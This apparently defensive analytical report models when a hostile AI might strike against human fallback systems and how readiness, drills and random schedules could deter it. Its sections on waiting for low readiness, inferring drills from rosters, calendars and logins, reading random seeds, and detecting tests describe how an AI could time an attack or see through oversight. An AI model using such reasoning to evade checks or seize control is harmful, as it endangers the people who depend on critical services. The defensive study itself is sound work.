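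In 2007, Los Angeles International Airport began using a program, ARMOR, to randomly schedule vehicle checkpoints on its approach roads and dog patrols in its terminals. In 2011, the US Coast Guard began using a similar program, PROTECT, to schedule boat patrols in the port of Boston. Both programs assume an attacker who knows the probability of each schedule but not which one will be drawn next. Officials estimate how much damage an attack on each place would do, and the program schedules more visits to the places where the damage would be greater, while keeping the visits irregular.

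PROTECT's developers compared the Boston patrols before and after its introduction. The old patrols had a visible pattern by day of the week, and the new ones were much more even. A team playing attackers also rated the patrols a better deterrent afterwards. This is useful evidence that the schedules had become harder to predict, but people playing attackers in an exercise may not choose as real attackers would.

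Measuring deterrence directly is much harder, because serious attacks on any one port or airport are rare. If a port would be attacked once every 20 years on average, and random patrols halved that risk, the chance of ten years without an attack would be 78 percent. It would be 61 percent if the patrols had no effect, so a decade without an attack would be only weak evidence that they work.

Attackers who give up rarely announce it, and some may have gone to another port. Years without an attack are even less informative when the enemy is prepared to wait, because until it strikes, a waiting attacker looks the same as one that has been deterred.

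Counting arrests is not a good substitute either. In Rajasthan, the number of drivers caught at the fixed checkpoints fell, which would have looked like success to anyone without accident records.

### From inspections to a single strike

A nursing home can learn from many past inspections, and a driver in Rajasthan could learn from one bad experience. An attacker with a single irreversible strike can't learn by trying, because it gets no second attempt if it misjudges when readiness is low.

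An attacker can still learn by watching, just as Gandhi and colleagues estimated the odds of an inspection from administrative records alone. They plotted the same curve for other inspections, including those of mines, public housing, drug manufacturers and New York restaurants, and in every case the time since the last visit was a good predictor of when the next would come.

Restaurants also have less at stake than an attacker might. A restaurant that slackens between inspections saves a little work and risks losing a few points. With so little to gain, many owners probably never study the inspection pattern, which would help explain why the measured effects are modest. An attacker that stands to gain or lose everything would have good reason to study a defender's pattern closely, so a defender would be unwise to treat 1.6 percent, or even 35 percent, as a measure of how much such an attacker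 could gain from a predictable gap.

None of these studies helps to estimate the survival factor δ, because the people and firms in them don't have to pass up a chance they may never get again. A nursing home that makes little effort this month will still be there next month, and a drunk driver who takes the back road gives up little. The studies show that ordinary people and firms notice gaps and use them, but not how long an attacker would be willing to wait for one.

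Some evidence suggests that the best pattern of enforcement depends on how well informed the opponent is. Banerjee and colleagues fitted a model of learning to their results and used it to find the best way to allocate 20 checkpoints over 120 days. They did this first for drivers with the beliefs that Rajasthan's drivers appear to have started with, and then for drivers who know the police's strategy from long experience.

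| Drivers | Length of the best campaign | Share of checkpoints on the main road | Fall in drink-driving |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Beliefs as estimated in Rajasthan | 100 days | 40% | 67% |
| Correct beliefs about the strategy | 20 days | 90% | 97% |

Against inexperienced drivers, the police do best to spread their checkpoints widely, because otherwise the drivers will discover that some roads are safe. Drivers who know the strategy already expect some checks on the other roads, so a few are enough to keep them from switching. (There do have to be some. With none at all, these drivers would move to the unwatched roads immediately.)

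The exact figures are unreliable because they depend on an estimate of how much drivers dislike meeting a checkpoint, and the standard error of that estimate is almost as large as the estimate itself. But they suggest that a pattern that works well against people who learn from experience may be wrong for an opponent that has worked out the odds in advance. Even the well-informed drivers in the simulation can't see when the campaign ends. An attacker that could see this would wait until the twenty-first day, when the campaign is over.

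The nursing homes may be a better guide to how defenders behave than to how attackers do. The people who maintain a fallback also have other work, and they would probably relax after an inspection just as nursing homes do. If inspectors visited a power station's backup control room every March, its crew would practise hard in February and less in the summer, when a visit was unlikely. An attacker could guess from the inspection calendar alone when the control room's readiness was low.

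If inspectors came with the same small probability every week, the crew would have no obvious time to relax, and their readiness would be steadier. If readiness has a concave response to the chance of inspection, as it does in nursing homes, it would also be higher on average and would not need to be randomized.

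## How high must average readiness be as dependence grows?

As dependence grows, average readiness has to change fast enough to offset the growth in what the attacker could win, so that waiting gives the attacker no advantage. It also has to stay above a level set by what the attacker would gain and lose, so that no strike is worthwhile.

### Keeping up with the stakes

Suppose readiness is hidden and failure costs the attacker nothing (C = 0). If mean readiness is m, a strike now is worth (1 − m)B. By next period B has grown by the factor G and the mean has moved to some new value m′, so the no-wait condition is

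(1 − m)B ≥ δ(1 − m′)GB

B cancels, which leaves

1 − m′ ≤ (1 − m)/(δG)

Call 1 − m the society's average vulnerability. Each period it can be at most 1/(δG) times what it was the period before.

With δ = 0.95 and dependence growing by 3 percent a period, δG is about 0.98, so vulnerability can rise from 0.40 to 0.41 and mean readiness can fall from 0.60 to about 0.59. If dependence grows by 8 percent, δG is about 1.03, so vulnerability has to fall to 0.39 and the mean has to rise to about 0.61. A constant mean is just enough when dependence grows by 5.3 percent.

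At 8 percent growth, the society has to halve its vulnerability every 27 periods. Starting from 0.60, mean readiness must rise by about one point per period at first, reaching 0.80 after 27 periods, 0.90 after 54 and 0.95 after 81. The later steps are smaller but probably not easier, because a society would presumably leave the hardest functions until last. It would also have to raise readiness while the people it relies on are losing practice.

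The next table gives the lowest mean allowed after ten periods, starting from 0.60.

| Growth in dependence per period | δ = 0.90 | δ = 0.95 | δ = 0.99 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 0 | 0.33 | 0.56 |
| 3% | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 8% | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| 15% | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.89 |

The attacker's patience matters about as much as the growth in dependence. At 3 percent growth, average readiness could fall to 0.15 without giving an impatient attacker a reason to wait, but it has to rise to 0.67 against a very patient one.

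More variance can't replace the rise in the mean, because an attacker that can't see the readiness level cares only about the average. If it can see the level, growth in dependence also tightens the limit on upward swings. Where protection has a threshold, hidden draws do help, but they give only a one-time gain. With the threshold at 0.8, the coin toss that averages 0.4 withstands half of all strikes. If dependence then grows by 8 percent, the share of strikes that succeed has to fall from 50 to 48.7 percent in the next period. The toss already gets the most protection possible from its average, so the average has to rise to about 0.41.

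This condition is a low standard. With 3 percent growth, a society could let its mean readiness fall from 0.60 to zero over about 42 periods without the attacker ever gaining by waiting. On the lowest path the condition allows, the strike payoff grows by 5.3 percent every period. To stop the payoff from growing, a defender must divide vulnerability by G each period, regardless of δ. Starting from 0.60, that requires a mean of 0.61 next period at 3 percent growth and 0.63 at 8 percent.

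### The level that deters

The level that deters a strike, B/(B + C), rises as B grows. With C = 3:

| B | Mean readiness needed to deter |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.50 |
| 9 | 0.75 |
| 27 | 0.90 |

The society's odds of withstanding a strike (its chance of withstanding one divided by its chance of not doing so) must exceed B/C, so tripling the prize, B, triples the odds required. If B grows by 8 percent per period, it rises from 1 to 9 in 29 periods. A society with a 0.60 chance of withstanding a strike starts safely above the threshold but falls below it after 20 periods.

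This threshold does not depend on δ, because an attacker will strike only if the payoff is positive, however much time they have left.

### Deterred for now

An attacker that would lose by striking today may still expect to gain by striking later, so it has a reason to wait. Suppose B = 3, C = 3 and mean readiness stays at 0.60. This is above the required 0.50, so a strike today has an expected payoff of 1.2 − 1.8 = −0.6. But if dependence grows by 3 percent a period, the expected payoff becomes positive after 14 periods.

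With δ = 0.95, the attacker does best to wait even longer, until the 43rd period. Its opportunity has only an 11 percent chance of lasting that long, but the plan is worth about 0.27 today, more than either striking now or giving up.

It lets 29 profitable periods go by because part of its payoff is still growing. Comparing a strike now with one next period gives the rule that the expected gain, (1 − m)B, must be at least

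(1 − δ)/(1 − δG)

times the expected loss, mC. Here that ratio is 2.33. The rule applies when δG is below 1. Above that, the attacker would wait for as long as the growth lasted.

Economists have found the same effect in investment decisions. McDonald and Siegel show that the rule "invest if benefits exceed costs" leaves out the value of being able to wait, and that for ordinary parameter values it may be best to wait until the benefits are twice the costs.

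To keep this attacker deterred, the society has to keep its mean readiness above the required level in every future period. A mean of 0.60 is enough for the first 13 periods, but by the 43rd the mean has to be at least 0.78. The attacker also has to believe that the society will keep this up, because if it expects the effort to lapse in ten years, it will wait until then.

Ellsberg (1960), in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, described the goal of American nuclear deterrence in similar terms: a strike must always look worse to the Soviet Union than waiting. He used the size of this gap as one index of how reliable deterrence was. A wide gap leaves room for mistaken estimates, for payoffs that change within the period, and for an opponent that acts on impulse or can't control its subordinates. A society whose mean is exactly at the bar has no such room. However, an attacker that is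 biding its time also prefers waiting until the day it strikes, so a wide gap today is reassuring only if the society also knows how B will change.

### How long an AI's opportunity lasts

Nobody seems to have measured δ or G for this purpose. Saklakov uses values from 0.25 to 0.98 per step for a factor like δ, but only as illustrations. However, there is evidence on how long AI companies keep their models in service, and we can use it to calculate what δ would be if only retirement could end an AI's opportunity.

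The service lives below come from Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, which lists retirement dates for its Claude models, and the equivalent list from OpenAI, which makes GPT. They are counted from the date in each model's name. The other columns assume that the opportunity ends at a constant rate and lasts, on average, as long as the model's service life.

| Model | Months in service | δ per month | Monthly growth in dependence above which waiting pays |
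| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 12 | 0.92 | 8.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14 | 0.93 | 7.4% |
| GPT-5 | 16 | 0.94 | 6.4% |
| o3 | 20 | 0.95 | 5.1% |
| Claude Opus 3 | 22 | 0.96 | 4.6% |
| GPT-4o (August 2024 version) | 29 | 0.97 | 3.5% |

If a period is a month, the δ of 0.95 used in most of the examples would suit an AI that expects to remain in service for about 20 months. Whatever the average service life, waiting is worthwhile only if the stakes grow by more than a factor of about 2.7 over that time.

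Service lives may be getting shorter. Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, cites trackers that put the typical life of a model at 6 to 12 months, down from 18 to 24. That is lower than anything in the table, perhaps because the trackers include preview versions, which companies withdraw quickly. Trišović (2026), in *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science*, tracked the use of 62 language models in more than 108,000 scientific papers and measured how long each model's use stayed above half its peak. Lifespans were 23 percent shorter with each later release year. The analysis leaves out models that are still gaining users, which may include more of the recent ones. This could exaggerate the trend, although the result holds when Trišović varies the minimum age of the models. The study also measures when scientists lose interest in a model, which may be long before or after a company withdraws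 it.

One better reason to doubt the table is that companies announce retirements in advance. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice, and OpenAI normally promises six months for its main models, though it lists only three for GPT-4.1. An AI that knows its retirement date and faces no other threat before then loses nothing by waiting until shortly before it. Its δ is 1 until the deadline and 0 afterwards, so any growth in the stakes would give it a reason to wait until the last safe moment.

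Retirement may also not be permanent. Claude Opus 3 is retired, but Anthropic still offers it to paying subscribers and to developers on request. The company has committed to preserving the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of its retired models and hopes to make past models publicly available again. OpenAI sometimes lets developers pay for dedicated capacity to keep using a model after its shutdown date. An AI that expected to return might treat retirement as temporary, although one answering a few subscribers' questions would have far fewer means of attack than one running half the country's ports.

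An opportunity can also end long before the model is retired. The operators may tighten their monitoring, or move the model out of a sensitive job while keeping it in service everywhere else.

A shorter service life would lower δ, which eases the requirement on the path of average readiness. It might also lower C, because an AI due for retirement in two months has little left to lose from a failed strike. If C falls from 3 to 1 while B stays at 3, the threshold for deterrence rises from 0.50 to 0.75. Saklakov's formula gives a similar result. In the example with a discount factor of 0.99, when the risk of shutdown rises from 1 to 10 percent per step, the reward that the AI would give up to escape human control rises from about 49 steps' worth to about 90.

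Ellsberg had a name for a related quantity. The "critical risk" is the chance of being struck first at which a country would rather strike than wait. If peace is worth 100 to it, striking first 60 and being struck first 0, the critical risk is 40 percent. If striking first comes to be worth 90, it drops to 10 percent. For an AI, shutdown would play the part of the enemy's first strike. (Whether such pressure would actually bring strikes forward is a separate question.)

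### Successors with the same aims

All of this assumes that an AI loses its chance to strike when a newer model replaces it. That assumption fails if the newer model has the same goals and would act on them, because the strike can still happen and the original AI loses nothing it cares about. The exception is an AI that cares about its own survival or experiences, which a successor can't have on its behalf.

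*Scheming AIs* (2023) notes that if a hypothetical GPT-6 has no incentive to help GPT-8 escape, it won't hide backdoors in its code for GPT-8 to use. But the paper raises the possibility that one style of training generally produces models that care about the same thing, in which case an early model might well make preparations to help a later one.

Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* considers a misaligned AI that is too weak to take over and expects more capable models to make it obsolete. (Redwood Research is an AI safety organisation.) It sees three ways in which a successor might still serve the AI's goals:

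- The successor happens to have similar goals. This is unlikely if training picks goals more or less at random from a wide range, and developers could make it less likely by changing the training data between generations.
- The successor takes over and rewards the earlier AI for its help. But the two can't agree on terms in advance, since one of them doesn't exist yet.
- The AI interferes with its successor's training. Redwood Research doubts this would work, because the company has already failed to give the AI the goals it wanted, and the AI would be attempting the same task in secret.

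Redwood Research therefore expects many early misaligned AIs to have poor prospects and so be willing to make deals with people. If that is right, replacement does shorten the time they have.

To calculate the effect on δ, suppose an AI's average service life is 20 months, so the monthly hazard is 0.05, and each successor shares its aims with some fixed probability. The opportunity ends only when a successor doesn't share them. The last column is for a society that starts at 0.60 while dependence grows by 3 percent a month.

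| Chance that a successor shares its aims | δ per month | Monthly growth above which waiting pays | Lowest mean allowed after a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 0.95 | 5.1% | 0.49 |
| 50% | 0.975 | 2.5% | 0.62 |
| 90% | 0.995 | 0.5% | 0.70 |
| 100% | 1 | any | 0.72 |

At 90 percent, the AI's aims outlast the AI itself long enough that its opportunity lasts 200 months on average, or nearly 17 years. A defender who looked only at how often models are replaced might think the attacker had a tenth of that time, and so expect it to act soon.

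A retired model's successor usually comes from the same company. Kim studied changes to public software projects and found that only about 8 percent of the projects that had to give up a retired model switched providers. Most moved to a newer model from the same provider, typically the designated replacement. If similar training tends to produce similar aims, this habit raises the chance that the next model shares the old one's aims.

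It would be useful to know whether current models mind being replaced. When Anthropic interviewed Claude Sonnet 3.6 before its retirement, it gave generally neutral answers about being retired. Those answers are weak evidence about an AI with hidden aims, which would have good reason to answer the same way.

### How fast the stakes grow

G should measure growth in what an attacker would win, but the available figures mostly count users. Trišović cites a survey in which 81 percent of researchers report using language models. That share can't grow much further, so any later growth in dependence would have to come from researchers handing over more of their work, which the survey wouldn't measure. It also doesn't show how many laboratories would have to stop work if the models disappeared, let alone how many hospitals or power stations.

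Kim's study comes closer to measuring dependence because it looks at what happens when a model is withdrawn. It covers more than 5,000 changes that match official retirements by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. For the models already withdrawn, an estimated 82 percent of the projects' switches came after the shutdown date. The length of notice made a large difference. After Anthropic's notices of 60 to 114 days, 89 percent of switches were late, compared with 13 percent for an OpenAI service with a full year's notice.

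Of the late switches that two coders confirmed as genuine, 40 percent were repairs to software in use and 45 percent were planned changes with no mention of a fault. In 8 percent of the genuine switches, the software had failed silently. One project's dog-breed identifier, for example, returned "Golden Retriever" every time.

These are mostly small software projects, and a hospital would presumably plan more carefully. But the failure they faced was announced publicly, with a date and a recommended replacement, and a hostile AI would provide none of these. The study also covers only one point in time. To estimate G, someone would have to repeat a test like this on critical functions every year and record how much stopped working each time.

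Without such a test, we can only use guesses. If AI systems went from running 10 percent of critical functions to 20 percent over three years, and B grew in proportion, G would be about 1.019 per month. At that rate, an AI with a 20-month service life would have no reason to wait if it had no like-minded successors, but it would have a reason if its successors were 90 percent likely to share its aims.

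The calculation must also include growth in the attacker's own ability. If C = 0 and the chance that a strike succeeds grows by a factor A each period, the payoff grows by A × G, just as if B had grown by that factor. With δ = 0.95, neither 3 percent growth in dependence nor 4 percent growth in ability is enough by itself to give the attacker a reason to wait, but together they raise the payoff by 7.1 percent, which is enough.

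If failure is costly, growth in the attacker's ability isn't exactly equivalent to growth in B, because greater ability makes success more likely and failure less likely. With B = C = 3 and readiness at 0.60, the chance of success is 0.40. Raising that chance by 4 percent adds 0.096 to the strike payoff, while raising B by 4 percent adds only 0.048. But the chance of success can't go above 1, so it can rise to at most two and a half times its starting value, while B has no ceiling.

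New models appear to come quickly. The software version tracker endoflife.date lists OpenAI's release of GPT-6.1 Sol on 29 September 2026 and GPT-6.2 Sol seven weeks later. But release dates don't show how much better each model is, and even a precise measure of general ability wouldn't show how much the improvement raised the chance of a successful strike.

A given model's weights also don't improve while it waits. It may gain access, tools or more copies of itself, but most of the growth in ability comes with the next model. Its incentive to wait therefore depends on whether it expects its successors to share its aims. An AI that expects them to have different aims has little time to act and gains little from their progress, so even a slowly falling mean readiness may give it no reason to wait. An AI that expects them to share its aims has a δ close to 1 and benefits from every improvement,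 so removing its incentive to wait would require mean readiness to rise steadily for as long as the improvements continued.

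## Can human fallback be varied at random without the AI noticing?

A society can vary its staffing, standby equipment and drill dates at random, but it probably can't hide these changes from an AI that helps run its rosters, messages and maintenance. Skill is harder to vary because people lose it over months, regardless of the schedule.

### What can change from month to month

Staffing can change fastest. Suppose fallback staff could carry 0.8 of critical functions when all are at work. If a manager tosses a coin each month and sends half of them on leave if it lands tails, readiness varies between 0.8 and 0.4, as in the earlier examples. Operators can also choose at random which backup generators to keep fuelled and tested. Drill dates are probably the easiest to randomize, since a drill takes only a day or two.

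Random leave wastes readiness, though, because the society has already paid to train the people it sends home and would be safer with them at work. Sending them home makes sense only if they have other jobs to do, or if it frees money for more readiness in other months.

A drill can raise skill quickly, but skill then declines until the next drill. If it decays at a rate of 0.5 a year, people who don't practise lose about 4 percent of it in the first month and 39 percent in the first year.

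### How fast skills fade

The broadest evidence comes from *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), a meta-analysis of 1,344 results from 457 reports on skills that involve movement. People who stop using such a skill lose half of what they gained from training after about 6.5 months when measured by accuracy, 13 months by speed and 11 months by mixed measures. An out-of-practice crew would therefore probably start making mistakes well before it slowed down. The rate of loss may also depend on the task's complexity and on whether people get occasional chances to do it.

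Some skills last longer. *Microsurgical skill decay in novices one year after training* reports that beginners kept about 76 percent of their gain in speed, 68 percent of their reduction in errors and 60 percent of their improvement in expert ratings. The 95 percent confidence interval for the errors figure is wide, from 25 to 92 percent. Most of the extra errors were dropped needles and threads. The median number of dropped needles rose from two just after training to ten a year later.

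How people train also affects how long they remember. According to *Training interval, feedback, and retention in cardiopulmonary resuscitation education*, people retain resuscitation skills better after several spaced sessions than after a single one. However, many of the reviewed studies followed people only briefly, and several had a moderate to high risk of bias.

Airline pilots are more like the people in a fallback, because they supervise automation and must take over when it fails. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The Flight Safety Foundation reports that the pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft by hand, even if they rarely practised. They had more serious problems with the thinking that manual flying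 requires, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without the navigation system. Casner told Inside Science that more capable automation makes the problem worse by leaving the pilot less involved.

A grid controller restarting a network after a blackout would probably depend mostly on the second kind of skill. The controller must work out what has failed and in what order to reconnect it, which is harder than operating the switches. A drill that tested only switching could make a crew look much readier than it was.

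### One drill a year

Suppose a drill restores readiness to 1, skill then decays at 0.5 a year, and the society holds one drill a year on average. As in the simplest examples, B = 1 and C = 0. The hazard h is 0.05 a year, so the attacker's opportunity lasts 20 years on average.

| Drills | What the attacker knows | Its best plan | Expected payoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Every 12 months | Only the interval | Strike now | 0.21 |
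| Random | Only the average rate | Strike now | 0.33 |
| Every 12 months | The dates, and a drill has just ended | Wait for the eve of the next drill | 0.37 |
| Random | Every past drill, and one has just ended | Wait for a gap of two years | 0.47 |

With regular drills, readiness falls from 1 to 0.61 over the year and averages

(1 − e^(−0.5))/0.5 ≈ 0.79

An attacker that doesn't know the dates expects the remaining 0.21 whenever it strikes.

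With exponentially timed drills, average readiness is 1/(1 + 0.5), or about 0.67, which gives the attacker 0.33. The society holds just as many drills, but random timing doubles the average time since the last one from six months to a year. The same doubling occurs with password resets in FlipIt. The society would need about 1.85 randomly timed drills a year to bring average readiness back to 0.79.

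If the attacker knows the regular dates, it waits until just before the next drill, when a strike succeeds 39 percent of the time. It has a 5 percent chance of losing its opportunity during the year, so just after a drill, the plan's chance of success is 0.39 × 0.95, or about 37 percent.

If the drills are random but the attacker sees each one, it can hold out for a long gap. Striking after two years without a drill is close to its best plan, and the value V of that plan just after a drill is

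V = 0.12 × 0.63 + 0.84V

The attacker has a 12 percent chance of going two years with no drill and its opportunity intact, and a strike then succeeds 63 percent of the time. It has an 84 percent chance of facing a drill first and starting again, and a 4 percent chance of losing its opportunity first. V is therefore about 0.47. Only one in seven gaps between drills lasts at least two years, so the attacker has to wait more than six years on average, but a hazard of 0.05 is low enough for it to wait that long.

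Random drills are better than regular ones only if the attacker can tell when regular drills happen but not when random ones do. In that case, randomizing lowers the attacker's payoff from 0.37 to 0.33. If the attacker sees both kinds of drill or neither, regular drills are better. In FlipIt, regular play is also better against an attacker that learns nothing.

Secret regular drills look best in the table, but one leaked date reveals all the others. When the timing is random, a leaked date soon stops being useful. An attacker that learned of a drill just after it ended, and saw none of the later ones, would do best to wait about 2.3 years, and its expected payoff would be only 0.29.

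A compromise is to hold one drill in each calendar year, on a secret day drawn at random. Mean readiness is then about 0.76, and no gap between drills can be longer than two years. An attacker that can't see the drills expects 0.21 from a strike at New Year and 0.25 from one in the middle of the year, so it has a slight reason to wait until then.

A decay rate of 0.5 a year is fairly optimistic, because it means people take nearly 17 months to lose half their skill, longer than any average in the meta-analysis. The next table shows what one drill a year would achieve at those rates, assuming exponential decay.

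| Time to lose half the skill | Mean readiness, regular drills | Mean readiness, random drills |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6.5 months | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| 11 months | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| 13 months | 0.74 | 0.61 |
| 17 months | 0.79 | 0.67 |

If accuracy is what counts, the society would have to hold a regular drill about every five months to reach a mean of 0.79.

### Military practice

Armed forces have long had to decide how much readiness to pay for in peacetime. *Military Readiness* (Betts, 1995) describes how American forces were unready for most of their wars and suffered for it in the first battles. The United States did not try to stay highly ready in peacetime until the Cold War.

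Keeping every unit ready is expensive, so armies often vary readiness on purpose. In a tiered system, some units have all the people, equipment and training they need, while others have less. The US Army used such a system from the 1980s until 2006, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Army's Regionally Aligned Readiness and Modernization Model*. In a cyclic system, units take turns being ready. If twelve units are each ready for four months a year and their turns are evenly staggered, four are always ready.

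The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Military Readiness* describes tiered readiness as a natural result of limited money, which can buy a large force that deploys slowly or a smaller one that deploys fast. The Congressional Research Service's *Military Readiness* (1998) covers the controversy over tiered readiness, including Congress's order that the Pentagon study it and a House bill to prohibit it. The Cato Institute defends it, arguing that low readiness was only one of many causes of two famous failures, the rout of an American task force early in the Korean War and the "hollow force" of the 1970s, when some ships couldn't sail for lack of spare parts and trained crews.

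Neither system depends on chance. The nearest thing to a policy of unpredictability is in the Department of Defense's *Summary of the 2018 National Defense Strategy* (2018), which tells the armed forces to be "strategically predictable, but operationally unpredictable". Under "Dynamic Force Employment", commanders were to use ready forces more flexibly while keeping enough in reserve for a major war. CNAS (2018), a Washington think tank, argued soon afterwards that the military couldn't carry out the strategy if it repeated the same deployments and exercises in the same places every year.

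This policy varies where the forces go and what they do there, but aims to keep their readiness high throughout. The same document calls for predictable budgets to restore readiness. It therefore offers little support for varying readiness itself, and includes no evidence on whether rivals found American deployments harder to predict.

Unpredictability also wears people out. The Congressional Research Service's account of the Army's readiness models quotes a warning that the force can handle a high tempo, but unpredictability puts it under an incredible amount of stress. If a fallback called people in at random, some of them might leave for jobs with regular hours.

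### Unannounced drills

In September 2019, the US military ordered 33 of the 61 ships in its reserve transport fleet to prepare for sea without notice (Mercogliano, *Turbo Activation*, 2021). These ships spend most of their time laid up in case of war. Within five days, 27 of the 33 were ready, just above the target of 80 percent (The Maritime Executive, *Activation Exercise Reveals Challenges Facing U.S. Sealift Fleet*, 2019). The military repeated the exercise on a smaller scale in August 2021.

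The exercise gave the military information that its paperwork didn't. The DoD Inspector General (2020) found that the Pentagon had spent $477.8 million over three years maintaining 35 of the reserve ships, or about $4.6 million per ship per year, without checking that they were as ready as their managers reported. The Pentagon planned to spend another $843.9 million over the next four years. If the exercise had been announced a month ahead, crews could have repaired the worst ships first, and it would have shown how well the fleet performs with a month's warning.

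But a drill without notice is secret only until it starts. Anyone watching the ports could see crews arrive and ships leave, and the press had reported the results by the end of the year. The payoff of 0.33 for hidden random drills requires much more secrecy, since the attacker must never find out that a drill took place.

### Random failures in software

Netflix runs a program called Chaos Monkey that shuts down the company's own servers at random. Each weekday, every group of servers has a fixed chance of having one server shut down, at a random time between 9 a.m. and 3 p.m. If the engineers choose an average gap of five working days between shutdowns, that chance is one in five.

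Engineers can also set a minimum gap between shutdowns, but then the timing is no longer memoryless. With a minimum of three working days, anyone who saw a shutdown on Monday would know there wouldn't be another on Tuesday or Wednesday. The limited hours are predictable too. They presumably ensure that engineers are at work if something goes wrong, but the program never tests a shutdown at 3 a.m. on a Sunday.

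Netflix's guide doesn't report how much disruption Chaos Monkey's random shutdowns cause or how many serious failures they prevent. Each shutdown probably causes little, because a company can replace a server in minutes. A hospital that switched off its automated systems at random would put patients at risk, and its staff couldn't regain a lost skill in minutes. Chaos Monkey also has a different purpose from random readiness. Its random timing is meant to make engineers' readiness steadier, so that they are prepared for a failure on any day, much as unpredictable inspections would in nursing homes.

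### The traces a drill leaves

An AI that helps run an organisation doesn't need anyone to tell it about a drill. It could notice:

- changes to leave, overtime and shifts, and the travel bookings that go with them;
- orders for fuel and spare parts, test runs of backup equipment, and maintenance that someone has moved to another week;
- messages that take longer to answer, or meetings that disappear from several calendars at once;
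- door records and logins to systems that people seldom use;
- a drop in its own workload when people take over some of its tasks.

Practice is the hardest part of human fallback to hide, because people can't practise doing an AI's job on the real system without taking that job away from the AI for a while. They could practise on a copy, but the AI may still notice that a dozen operators have stopped sending it requests. If the AI sees nothing unusual for eight months, it can also infer that there has probably been no drill and that skills have faded.

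Even if each trace reveals very little, the AI could combine many of them. In the coin toss between 0.8 and 0.4, a signal that is right more than 55 percent of the time restores the attacker's reason to wait. If the AI had 25 independent signals, each right 53 percent of the time, and went with the majority, it would be right about 62 percent of the time, or about 73 percent with 100 signals. Adding more real traces would help less than this because they overlap. Overtime and door records, for example, partly reflect the same people coming to work.

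The society could fake the traces of a strong month during weak ones. If every strong month leaves traces and the AI always notices them, the society would have to fake them in at least 82 percent of weak months to keep the AI from being more than 55 percent sure that a month with traces is strong. If a convincing fake requires real people at their posts, it would be simpler to keep readiness steady by having them there all the time.

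Separating the fallback from the AI's systems is probably more promising. The fallback could keep its rosters on paper, buy its own supplies and use phones that the AI doesn't manage. This would also prepare it to work without the AI. But the people in the fallback usually have other jobs, and the AI could notice their absence from the systems they use there. Full separation would need full-time staff, whose skills would fade more slowly if they did real work by hand every day. With such a staff, there would be little reason to vary readiness.

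### What AI models infer from small cues

No one seems to have tested whether an AI can work out an organisation's readiness from its office records. The closest evidence comes from research on whether models can tell they are being tested, which also requires inferring a hidden fact from small cues.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models whether each transcript in a set came from a test (413 transcripts) or real use (333). They report the results as AUROC, the chance that a model gives a random test transcript a higher "test" score than a random real one. Guessing would give 0.50, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. In every family of closed models, the newest did best, so later models would probably do better.

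If the scores for both kinds of transcript follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.76 corresponds to judging single transcripts correctly about 69 percent of the time, and 0.89 to about 81 percent. An attacker that could judge readiness this well in the coin toss would expect between 0.45 and 0.50, compared with 0.40 if it had no information about readiness. These figures are only a rough guide, because judging readiness may be much harder or much easier than judging transcripts.

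In another experiment by Li and colleagues, six models judged transcripts of real use that the same six had produced. All the judges found Claude Opus 4.5's transcripts the most like real use, mainly because of the way it writes. The researchers then had the judge models rewrite the end of each conversation, replacing up to nine messages, but the difference remained. A manager who deletes the last few messages about a drill may likewise leave plenty of evidence in the earlier ones.

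Asking a model whether something is a test may prompt it to notice cues it would otherwise ignore, so the scores may overstate what it would notice unprompted. The method also assumes the model answers honestly, but a hostile AI that had worked out the drill schedule would have good reason to deny it.

Researchers can sometimes examine a model's internal activity instead. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, found that this activity differs between tests and real use, even though no one trained the model to tell them apart, and that a simple classifier can detect the difference. A defender with access to an AI's internals might use the same method to check whether the AI can tell strong months from weak ones, but would have to show the AI real records from both.

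There is also evidence that concealment can work. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, built an imitation of Claude Code, a programming assistant, by studying the tools and requests of the real one. They then gave models simulated versions of ordinary tasks from their own institute's work. When the models compared these with transcripts of real use, most did worse than chance at picking out the simulation, and the best was right 62 percent of the time. (Comparing two transcripts is easier than judging one alone. On the bell-curve assumption, 62 percent corresponds to about 59 percent for single transcripts, which is still above the limit in the coin toss.)

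The imitation worked much less well when the task was unusual. Souly and colleagues ran scenarios in which a model had a chance to sabotage AI safety research, and all the models they tested could tell these from ordinary use more often than not. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned, without being asked, that the scenario might be a test in 26.5 percent of cases when it answered without reasoning first and 36.3 percent when it reasoned. For a preview version of Claude Opus 4.5, the figures were 12.7 and 17.1 percent.

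Fallback practice is easiest to hide when it looks like ordinary work. If people at a port do a random share of the scheduling by hand every week, the AI can infer very little from one more manual shift. A drill in which everyone at the port pretends that the computers have failed is much harder to hide, but it may be the only way to find out whether the port could cope.

### Where the random numbers come from

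The draw has to come from a source that the AI can neither predict nor read. Most computer programs generate "random" numbers with a formula that starts from a number called a seed, and anyone who knows the formula and the seed can reproduce the sequence. If the AI maintains the computer that makes the draw, it may be able to see both. Even a true random source doesn't help if someone types the result into a calendar that the AI manages. Rolling dice in a room without cameras or microphones would be safer.

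People shouldn't choose the dates themselves, because when they try to imitate chance they tend to switch too often and avoid long runs. A fair coin tossed once a week for a year has about an 83 percent chance of landing the same way at least five times in a row, but a manager trying to look random would seldom choose five weak weeks in a row. Suppose the manager switches between 0.8 and 0.4 in 60 percent of weeks, when a coin would switch in 50 percent. An attacker that learned last week's level could guess that it had switched and be right 60 percent of the time, which is enough to give it a reason to wait.

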